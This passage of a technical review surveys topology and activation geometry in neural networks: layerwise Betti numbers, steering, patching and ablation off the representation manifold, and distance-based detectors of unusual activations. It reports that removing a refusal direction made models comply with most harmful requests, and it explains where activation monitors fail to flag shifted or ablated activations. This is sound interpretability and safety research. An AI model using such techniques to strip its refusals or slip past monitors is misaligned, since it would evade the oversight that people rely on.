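They trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers and usually 15 to 50 neurons per layer. They kept only networks that classified every training point correctly and got about 0.01% of new points wrong. They also trained until the outputs were concentrated near 0 and 1, which squeezes each class almost to a point at the output. The results may therefore reflect very thorough training more than what classification requires.

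The team measured the distance between two points by the number of steps between them in a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours (14 for the discs, 35 for the other data sets). They adjusted the graph and the scale until the input data gave the correct Betti numbers, then used the same settings in every layer.

In all three data sets, the Betti numbers fell from layer to layer and nearly always ended at the values for a single piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. In a small ReLU network with three neurons per layer, five discs became four pieces, then two, then one. The linked rings were the hardest to simplify, and with tanh their loops remained through many layers.

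Reducing the number of layers concentrated the changes in the last few layers. Width mattered less. Networks with 15 and 50 neurons per layer behaved almost identically on the rings and spheres, although narrow networks simplified the discs faster than wide ones, and a layer of only three neurons forced a large change.

The team then repeated the experiment on handwritten digits, signals from pulsars, banknotes and faults in electric motors, where the networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy. For images of the digit 0, they report the sum of β₀, β₁ and β₂ at several scales:

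| Scale | Activation function | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | tanh | 525 | 408 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| 1.5 | Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | ReLU | 525 | 199 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | tanh | 6 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | Leaky ReLU | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | ReLU | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a scale of 3.5, the total is already 1 at the input, so the layers have nothing to simplify. Nobody knows the true topology of the set of handwritten zeros, so there is no independent way to choose between the scales.

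### Simplification that the mathematics rules out

The leaky ReLU results have a deeper problem, because the measured total Betti number of the digit data fell from 340 to 1 across layers 2 to 8, which almost certainly cannot change any Betti number. Leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2, so it is invertible. Layers 1 to 9 of the digit network all have ten neurons, so the weight matrices between them are ten-by-ten, and such a matrix is invertible unless its determinant is exactly zero.

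Naitzat and colleagues are aware that tanh cannot change topology either, and attribute its effect to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to 1, so large positive inputs all give the same output. Leaky ReLU does not flatten large inputs this way, so most of its apparent simplification must come from changes in the distances between points.

Such changes are easy to produce. One example starts with 300 random points from each of two discs of radius 1, whose centres are 10 apart horizontally, and shrinks the horizontal direction a thousandfold. This map is invertible and keeps the discs separate, but it reduces the gap between them to 0.008. About half of a typical point's 14 nearest neighbours then belong to the other disc, so all the points form a single connected piece in the graph.

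In the disc experiments, β₀ rose between layers in some tanh networks, which is another sign of this problem. A continuous map cannot increase β₀, so at least one of the two counts must have been wrong in each case.

A neighbour graph has an advantage over straight-line distance because layers stretch some regions and shrink others, so a fixed distance would not be comparable across layers. But the graph cannot distinguish pieces that have merged from pieces that are very close together. The experiments are good evidence that trained classifiers gather each class into a compact cluster. The best evidence that they actually change the topology is ReLU's lead over leaky ReLU, but even that could come from a difference in how strongly the two squeeze the data.

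### Networks that also have to reconstruct their inputs

Training a network to reconstruct its input should discourage it from merging the representations of different inputs. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in networks that compute their activations by repeatedly reducing the prediction errors between neighbouring layers. The same process can run in reverse to produce an approximate input from a class label.

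They trained 30 networks of each design on the nine discs, to at least 99.9% accuracy, and measured when simplification happened by the average layer at which pieces disappeared, so if four pieces vanished at layer 3 and four at layer 5, the average would be 4. Predictive coding networks simplified the discs 3.6 layers later on average than ordinary networks of the same size, a large difference for networks with eight hidden layers.

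Smaller networks simplified the topology in earlier layers. Networks that simplified it earlier also reconstructed inputs less accurately, with a correlation of −0.58 between the average layer at which simplification happened and the reconstruction error. Shaw and colleagues suggest that early merging destroys information that reconstruction needs. Network size could also explain part of the correlation, since larger networks may reconstruct better for other reasons.

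Some of these networks also used tanh or leaky ReLU, so the pieces may again have moved closer together without actually joining. The summary measure makes this harder to detect because it counts every fall in β₀ as permanent. If one layer pushed two pieces together and the next pulled them apart, the measure would still record a merger. On handwritten digits, Shaw and colleagues focused on scales of 0.2 and 0.3. At smaller scales the points were mostly disconnected, and at larger ones they quickly became a single piece.

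### Following loops through language models

Studies of language models have not found the steady simplification seen in small classifiers. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) recorded the last-token activations for sets of 500 prompts in four 32-layer models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In every layer, they linked each prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles these links formed. They used *zigzag persistence*, which tracks a loop from one layer to the next through the links and triangles that both layers share.

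Many loops appeared in the early layers and soon vanished. Loops that formed in the middle layers tended to last longest, and later layers made smaller adjustments. In the last two or three layers, the number of new loops rose sharply. Removing blocks of five layers affected the models' accuracy in a similar pattern. Removing early layers reduced accuracy the most, while removing most later ones reduced it only a little.

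These loops need not correspond to holes in any surface. Linking each of 500 points to four neighbours creates at least 1,000 links, but 499 are enough to connect all the points without a loop. Any such graph therefore has at least 501 independent loops before the triangles are filled in. Gardinazzi and colleagues also chose four neighbours because that number gave the most holes. Their method is better for showing when prompts change neighbours than for finding the topology of a manifold.

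In *Hidden Holes*, Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024) studied the activations of the tokens within single sentences. They combined the Betti numbers into a score called *perforation*, in which each loop adds log 2 (about 0.69) and each cavity adds log 3 (about 1.10). In an LSTM, an older language model that reads one token at a time and updates a memory, the score for the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens during training, equivalent to about 20 loops. In a small Pythia transformer, the score quickly fell below 2 in every layer and stayed there. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) also reports that transformer layers have few loops and almost no cavities, and that this changes little with depth. If these counts are right, transformer representations have few holes for later layers to remove.

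But small samples can easily miss holes. Naitzat and colleagues quote a theorem by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger that guarantees the correct Betti numbers if every point on a manifold is within about 0.39 times the manifold's reach of a sample point. A circle needs 9 points to meet this condition. A 10-dimensional sphere needs at least 120,000, and a 20-dimensional one about 2.7 billion. Smaller samples might still reveal the hole, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

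*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) draws samples of 160 from 250 prompts per condition and measures only connected pieces and loops. Such samples can't show whether activations have higher-dimensional holes. The choice of prompts also affects the measured topology. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) found that activations usually formed fewer loops when the prompts contained hidden malicious instructions.

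### What topology means for discrete prompts

A language model has only finitely many possible prompts, so their last-token activations at any layer form a finite set of points. Strictly, β₀ is the number of distinct points and every other Betti number is zero. The topology can change between layers only if two prompts produce exactly the same activation.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activation in the final layer. If the model uses smooth functions such as GELU, the squared distance between the two activations is an *analytic* function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random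 initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation. Training preserves this property, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive volume to one with no volume.

They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the representations of two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at every token position. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly in GPT-2 Small.

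*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities, and notes that real models store numbers with finite precision. An activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so each token can carry about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, so some of these prompts must produce the same activation.

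Even where the theorem applies exactly, it does not settle whether layers simplify the shape of the data. For example, the 12 points on the circle can be projected onto a line tilted slightly so that no two land in the same place. This map is one-to-one on the 12 points, but it removes the loop. A model could flatten a ring of months in the same way while still giving every month its own activation.

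The theorem also covers only the activations that prompts produce, not the space between them. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that individual parts of a transformer are not one-to-one on that space. Layer normalization, for example, gives almost the same output for an activation and double that activation. A surface fitted through the activations could therefore fold or cross itself even if no two prompts produce the same activation.

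A topological claim about a language model is useful only if it specifies a scale. The days of the year would make a good test, because there are 365 of them and their order is known. Researchers could average the activations for each date, divide the distances in each layer by that layer's typical distance between dates, and measure the range of ε over which the yearly loop persists. If this range shrank with depth in trained models but not in untrained ones, that would be evidence that training flattens the loop, even if the model could still tell every date apart.

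## Interventions that move activations off the manifold

Researchers often change an activation partway through a network's computation and let the later layers continue from there. *Steering* adds a vector to the activation to change the model's behaviour. *Patching* replaces all or part of the activation with values from another input, and *ablation* removes information from it to see whether the output changes. If the new activation is unlike any the network normally produces, the response of the later layers may reveal little about how they usually work.

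Researchers make most steering vectors by averaging a model's activations over each of two groups of prompts, such as prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and subtracting one average from the other. They then replace an activation h with h + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ sets the strength.

### Three meanings of "off the manifold"

An activation can be off the manifold in any of these senses:

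- It is *unreachable* if no input produces exactly that activation.
- It is *improbable* if natural inputs rarely produce an activation near it.
- It is *far from a fitted surface* if it lies well away from a curve or surface that researchers have fitted to some set of activations.

An activation can be on the manifold in one of the three senses and off it in another. A string of random characters produces an activation that is reachable but may be improbable. The average of 20 "Wednesday" activations is almost certainly unreachable, but it lies on any curve that passes through the weekday averages. An ordinary sentence about cooking produces a probable activation that may be far from the weekday curve.

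### A shortcut across the weekday circle

Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, close to the arrangement found in several language models. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(3π/7), or 0.22, from the centre. For neighbouring days, the midpoint is 0.90 from the centre, so short steps stay much closer to the circle.

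The straight path still passes through the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday. If the later layers picked the day whose direction best matched the activation, they would pick Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. But they would pick Tuesday and Wednesday for only 14% of the straight path each, compared with a third of the arc each. If the seven days were instead equally far from one another in six dimensions, the layers would never pick Tuesday or Wednesday, and the answer would jump from Monday to Thursday.

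Ablation can also leave the circle. Suppose the circle's centre is 3 units from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane.

| Ablation | Replacement | Distance from the nearest day |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The origin | 3.16 |
| Mean | The average activation, at the circle's centre | 1 |
| Resampling | The activation for a randomly chosen day | 0 |

Of all single replacements, the mean has the smallest average squared distance to the natural activations, but it lies at the centre, where no day is represented. The later layers might respond to the centre as they would to an unknown day. This is plausible because Gupta and colleagues found that sentences expressing uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre. The later layers might also respond in some unforeseen way.

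Resampling gives an activation that represents a real day, but it substitutes a wrong day instead of removing the information about the day. It also changes the activation more, by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for replacing it with the mean. If earlier tokens or the rest of the activation still reflect the original day, the combination may be improbable even though the new part is natural by itself.

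### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always produces an activation that no prompt can produce. The activations that prompts produce are separate points with no volume, so a steering vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of moving an activation exactly onto one of them.

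Researchers calculate real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors are not random. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the steering vector as a function of the model's weights. The argument Nikolaou and colleagues used to show that different prompts almost never share an activation then extends to steered activations. Mishra and colleagues also show that a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation exactly at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

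They tested the result on three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using one vector that suppresses refusals and one that produces an "evil" persona. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts worked on unsteered activations but failed at the first token on every steered prompt. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering.

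This need not mean that the steered activation is strange. If x is the original token's activation and y is another token's, then x + λv is closer to y only if

$$2\lambda\, v\cdot(y - x) > |y - x|^2$$

If v is perpendicular to the differences between tokens, the left side is zero, and the original token stays nearest no matter how strong the steering is.

They also added up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests to the prompt. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied with a new request, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Prompting and steering can therefore produce similar behaviour through different activations.

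We can infer little about an activation's effect from the fact that it is unreachable. Moving a natural activation by a billionth of its length in a random direction also makes it unreachable with probability 1, yet the output barely changes because the network is continuous. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt's activation can come to a steered one. Their theorems also do not account for rounding, although a test on a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results. They rightly warn that successful steering does not prove that some prompt could cause the same behaviour. But the theorems do not rule out such a prompt, because different activations can lead to the same text.

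### Steering along a fitted curve

The third sense of "off the manifold" allows a more useful comparison, between paths that follow a fitted curve and paths that leave it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They used questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "What is four days after Monday?", and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

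They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens. They measured the distance between outputs p and q by the *Hellinger distance*:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left|\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\right|$$

This is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. The weekday outputs form a ring because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on the days next to it.

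To steer between two answers, the team replaced the activation with each of 50 points along either the fitted curve or a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved steadily through the answers in between. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single answer.

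They scored each path's unnaturalness by how far its outputs lay from the output curve:

$$E = \int_0^1 -\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i(t)}\;dt$$

Here p(t) is the output at position t along the path, and q(t) is the closest point on the output curve. In a reverse experiment, they started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. They used R² to measure how closely these activations followed the activation curve, with the straight line as a baseline.

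| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output-curve distance: along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output-curve distance: straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Unnaturalness: curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Unnaturalness: straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R², reverse experiment: recovered path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
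| R², reverse experiment: straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that activations and outputs share a geometry, and that steering should follow it. Steering along the curve does better in all the comparisons, but in some of them that result was almost guaranteed.

The correlations between distances along the two curves would be high for nearly any pair of curves that pass through the answers in the same order. If 91 ages were evenly spaced along both curves, the correlation would be 1, whatever their shapes. Randomly and independently varying the length of each step by 30% would lower it only to about 0.99. The straight-line correlations are also a poor baseline because they compare straight distances between activations with curved distances between outputs. The straight distance between two outputs that hardly overlap is close to 1 whether the ages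 are 20 and 21 or 20 and 90, so straight distances between activations might agree well with straight distances between outputs.

The steering experiment is better evidence because it changes the activations, but the curve passes through the average for every intermediate answer. Any path through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday would probably produce those answers, even if the days were seven separate clusters. A useful control would connect the same averages with straight segments. If that path worked equally well, the shape of the curve between the averages would not matter. The jumps along the longer straight line suggest that a two-dimensional circle does not fully describe the weekdays, since a straight path across one would still pass the days in order.

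The ratios between the two methods' unnaturalness scores, from 2.6 to 3.0, are safer to use than the individual scores, which are harder to interpret. If the scores are the average that the formula describes, the 5.21 for ages would mean a typical overlap of about 0.5% with the nearest natural output, which is very low for the method meant to keep outputs natural.

In the reverse experiment, the team searched over 32 coordinates. A weekday output has eight probabilities that add up to 1, so it sets at most seven conditions on those coordinates, and many activation paths could produce the same outputs. The R² of 0.77 also measures only movement in the directions in which the fitted path extends, so it does not rule out large departures in other directions.

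Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so its activations may resemble the outputs partly because little computation remains. Repeating the experiment at earlier layers would test this.

### Surfaces and video

The same team extended the method to surfaces, using a task like Hosseini and colleagues' random walks over a grid of words. They fitted a two-dimensional sheet to the activations for a 5-by-5 grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the predicted position vertically with little horizontal change, and moving along the other did the reverse. Moving in a straight line instead again made the predicted position jump. Separate control of two coordinates is less likely to happen by chance than getting points in the right order along a curve.

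Another experiment used a network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But the "output" probabilities for the car's position were calculated from the distances between the activation and the average activation for each position, so much of the agreement is built in. The predicted frames are stronger evidence. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the activations followed the curve, but it blurred and then suddenly appeared near its destination when they followed the straight line.

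### Steering a prediction's average without changing its spread

Moving activations along a straight path can also change a property the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from normal distributions. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 followed a curve.

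They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. When the straight path reached a mean of 500, the predictions were spread much more widely than intended. A path along a fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. A method based on linear probes did too, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

The widening is not an inevitable result of averaging. The logarithm of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and

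$$\frac{(x-300)^2 + (x-700)^2}{2} = (x-500)^2 + 200^2$$

Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 therefore gives a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. Apart from a final normalization, the model's scores for the next token are linear in its last-layer activations. If its predictions were exactly normal distributions and there were no final normalization, moving along the straight path would shift the mean without changing the standard deviation. The widening that Sarfati and colleagues observed must come from the normalization or from differences between the model's predictions and normal distributions, such as heavier tails.

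### Learning the surface instead of choosing it

A researcher who fits a curve through averages has to know the answers in advance and decide whether they form a line or a loop. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* by training an encoder so that the distances between its codes match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The steering path is the shortest under the encoder's induced metric, with a small constant added so that steps that do not change the code still have some length.

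On the four tasks from Wurgaft and colleagues, the learned paths scored 12 times better on naturalness for weekdays and 2.4 times better for months, but worse for letters and ages. They also made the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as the better of the two earlier methods did. Oozeer and colleagues point out that this second comparison is uneven because their method replaces all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the earlier methods replace only the part within 64 principal components and keep the rest from the original prompt.

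This detail also limits what "on the manifold" can mean for the fitted curves. Each steered activation combines a point on a curve of averages with a remainder from one particular prompt. The point lies on the curve, but the combination may still be improbable, because the curve describes one concept in a small part of the space. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation can be useful for steering. This is a weaker claim than the manifold hypothesis, because they do not assert that a true smooth manifold exists.

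### Harmless and harmful departures

An unnatural activation matters for research only if it leads to a wrong conclusion. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) first show how easily interventions produce such activations. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. This kind of patching can produce points outside any region except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. The researchers also found that three common methods produce measurably unnatural activations: adding differences between average activations, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and patching learned subspaces.

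Many conclusions still hold when an intervention moves activations off the manifold, if later layers ignore the change. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the result. Steering vectors are ambiguous for the same reason. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, so a vector that works need not be the direction the model uses.

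A departure is what Grant and colleagues call *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Their example has three ReLU units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network outputs class A if the sum of the units is positive and class B otherwise. Class A's natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B's are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit u₃ is zero for all four.

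The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u₁ and u₂ are zero but u₃ is 0.5. The network now outputs class A, as intended, but only because of u₃, which it never uses to recognise class A.

The effect may also depend on context. In a larger version of the network, u₃ also contributes to a class C. Adding 0.8 to another coordinate that supports class C switches the steered activation from A to C, but leaves all four natural activations in their original classes. The switch would not appear in a test that left this other coordinate unchanged.

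An activation that lies between natural activations does not always preserve their meaning. In the example, class A's average activation, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between two natural activations, but all three units are zero there and the network outputs class B.

### A penalty for unnatural patches

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn which subspace to patch. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of properties, then penalize the distance between the patched activation and this average. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less effective.

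On artificial data, training with the penalty alone instead of the usual objective reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. This distance is how far points must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Under both objectives, the patches produced the intended answer in more than 99% of cases. Subspaces learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

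Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It also pulls activations towards averages, so if the remaining variation formed a ring, the target would be the ring's empty centre. Using the nearest individual activation with the right properties as the target would avoid this, but the target would then depend more on chance details of the sample.

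### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching activations along a direction can make it seem that a model stores a concept there, even when the model does not use that direction. According to Grant and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen when the patch combines a direction that later layers ignore with a *dormant* one, which affects the output but does not vary between natural inputs.

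Let n be an ignored unit direction along which the concept varies, and let a be a perpendicular dormant one. A researcher patches along u = (n + a)/√2, using two activations that differ by 2n. The part of this difference that lies along u is

$$(2n\cdot u)\,u = \sqrt{2}\,u = n + a$$

The patch therefore moves the activation one unit along a, although the two original activations did not differ in that direction. The output changes, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model reads the concept from u.

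In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues objected that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. For example, a model might write a concept along (1, 1)/√2 but read only the first coordinate. That direction correctly describes where the concept is stored, yet half of its squared length lies in the second coordinate, which the model ignores. An ignored component is therefore not enough to discredit a patch. A better check is whether the patch moves activations outside their natural range along any direction that affects the output. It does in the first example, since a was constant, but not in the second, where the patched values all come from natural activations.

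### Small and large perturbations

The distance an activation moves poorly predicts how much the output changes. Sarfati and colleagues cite work by Heimersheim and Mendel, who found "activation plateaus" in GPT-2, regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output. Very large changes tend to produce degenerate text.

Superposition could explain the plateaus. If many features share the same dimensions, a network has to suppress small interference, perhaps by responding to a feature only above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A push along the feature's direction reaches it at a length of 0.5. A random push typically needs a length of 32, because only about 1/64 of its length lies along any given direction. Even with a million features, a random push would not reach the threshold for any of them until its length was about 7. Random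 pushes can therefore move an activation far from its natural position with little effect, while a much shorter push along a relevant feature's direction changes the answer.

Steering can also be useful when it pushes activations well outside their natural range. Mishra and colleagues removed the refusal direction in seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every model then complied with at least 91% of 572 harmful requests, as measured by a crude check for refusal phrases. Someone who only wants to control a model may accept unnatural activations if the outputs are right, but a researcher studying how the model normally works has to show that the same pathway operates on natural inputs.

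Some of the damage from strong steering may come from changing the activation's length rather than from moving it off a curved manifold. Many models rescale each activation to a standard length before using it. If a steering vector is perpendicular to the original activation and equally long, this rescaling shrinks the original activation's contribution by 29%, and if the vector is three times as long, by 68%. Random perpendicular vectors of the same length cause the same shrinkage, so comparing against them would separate this effect from the effect of direction.

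When a straight path cuts across a circle, how much its change in length matters depends on where the circle's centre is. If the centre is at the origin, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday has 22% of the length of the days themselves. Rescaling it puts it back on the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday, so correcting the length is the same as following the curve. If the centre is 3 units from the origin, as in the ablation example, the halfway point is only 5% shorter than the days, and rescaling leaves it almost as far from the circle as before.

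## Distance from normal activations as a detector of unusual inputs

An unusual input can move a model's activations out of their normal range even when no researcher has altered them. A monitor could look for this by storing the activations for a set of normal inputs and flagging any new input whose activations lie far from them. This works only if the stored sample is enough to show where normal activations lie, unusual inputs produce activations somewhere else, and the chosen distance is larger for unusual inputs than for normal ones.

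"Unusual" can mean any of these:

- An *out-of-distribution* input comes from a different source than the normal ones, such as a poem sent to a system that sorts legal contracts.
- An *adversarial* input is one that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to cause an error.
- A *mechanistic anomaly* is an output that the model produces for an unusual reason, even if the input looks ordinary.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, proposed looking for mechanistic anomalies, which are inputs that a model processes in an unusual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are identical, so only the model's internal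 processing could reveal the difference. An odd input that the model processes in the normal way would not count as an anomaly.

### Six scores and the shapes they assume

Let h be the new activation, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the normal ones. For all six scores, a higher value means a more unusual activation.

- *Mahalanobis distance* measures the distance from the mean in standard deviations along each principal direction: $D^2 = (h-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. As *ReMaD* (2026) explains, ordinary distance treats a cluster as a sphere, while this one allows an ellipsoid. If the normal inputs belong to known classes, researchers usually give each class its own mean and use the smallest distance.
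- *Relative Mahalanobis distance* is $D^2 - D_0^2$, where $D_0$ is the distance from a second ellipsoid fitted to broad background data. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the subtraction separates what is new for this task from what is rare in general.
- *Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from h to its k-th nearest stored activation. It allows any shape but needs a dense sample.
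- The *residual* is the length of the part of h − μ that lies outside the leading principal components. It assumes that normal activations lie near a flat subspace.
- *Local intrinsic dimension* uses the distances $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ from h to its nearest stored activations, and equals $-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$. It assumes that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional set. From a point well off that set, the nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, which makes the estimate high.
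- *Negative log-likelihood* is −log p(h), where p is the density of a generative model fitted to the normal activations. It allows any shape that the model can learn.

*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) shows that if the generative model is a single Gaussian, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Both scores therefore rank inputs identically.

### A large shift in one of many directions

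If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of 4,096 squared standard normal variables, with a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √8192, or about 90. An unusual input that shifts the activation by five standard deviations along one direction adds only 25 to the squared distance on average.

Detectors are usually scored by the *AUROC*, the probability that a random unusual input scores higher than a random normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Using the full distance to detect this shift gives an AUROC of about 0.58, although a detector that measured only the direction of the shift would score above 0.999. The shift would have to be almost 15 standard deviations for the full distance to reach 0.95. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't help either, because the squared distance between two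 normal activations is about 8,192.

Using only 32 directions raises the AUROC to about 0.95 if they include the shifted one, but without it the AUROC is 0.5. The relative distance is a way to choose directions automatically. If the background data match the normal data except for a much wider spread along the shifted direction, the other 4,095 terms cancel. If the background data have the same spread as the normal data in every direction, all the terms cancel and the score can't detect the shift.

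Small samples make this problem worse. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 activations has zero variance in at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions, so it has no inverse. Researchers either ignore these directions or add a small constant to every variance. The choice of constant can dominate the score.

### The empty centre of a circle

Suppose normal activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Their mean is the centre and their variance is 1/2 in each direction, so D² is 2 everywhere on the circle and 0 at the centre. Under the fitted Gaussian, the centre therefore counts as the most normal point, although no normal activation is near it. A monitor of this kind would not flag mean ablation of the weekday circle, because the ablation moves activations to the centre.

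The residual also misses the centre, because the centre lies in the same plane as the circle. Nearest-neighbour distance detects it easily, as does local intrinsic dimension, which is 1 on the circle and infinite at the exact centre.

A Gaussian fit can also detect the centre of the circle if it uses labels. If the fit gives each weekday its own mean, with a spread of 0.23 radii in every direction, the centre has a D² of about 19, while normal activations average 2. Flagging unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones also works for the circle. It fails for the closed curve with 100 frequencies, because D² is 200 everywhere on the sphere that contains the curve, both on and off the curve.

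### Early results on image classifiers

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made Mahalanobis distance a standard way to detect unusual inputs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested how well different scores could detect photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. The classifier's highest output probability, a measure of confidence, gave an AUROC of 0.899, while Mahalanobis distance at the last feature layer gave 0.939. Combining distances from several layers and slightly adjusting each image before scoring raised the AUROC to 0.991.

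With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the method also detected 95.8% of the adversarial images from one well-known attack, compared with 82.9% for a detector based on local intrinsic dimension.

Lee and colleagues justify the ellipsoids by a theorem. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form that a standard classifier computes. But the converse is false. The same form follows whenever

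$$p(h \mid c) \propto g(h)\,e^{w_c\cdot h}$$

where $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for class c and g can be any function that all the classes share. In particular, g could be concentrated near a curved surface. A classifier can therefore be accurate without having ellipsoidal classes, and the good results are better support for the method than the theorem is.

How well Mahalanobis distance detects adversarial images also depends on the network. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images.

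### Unfamiliar prompts

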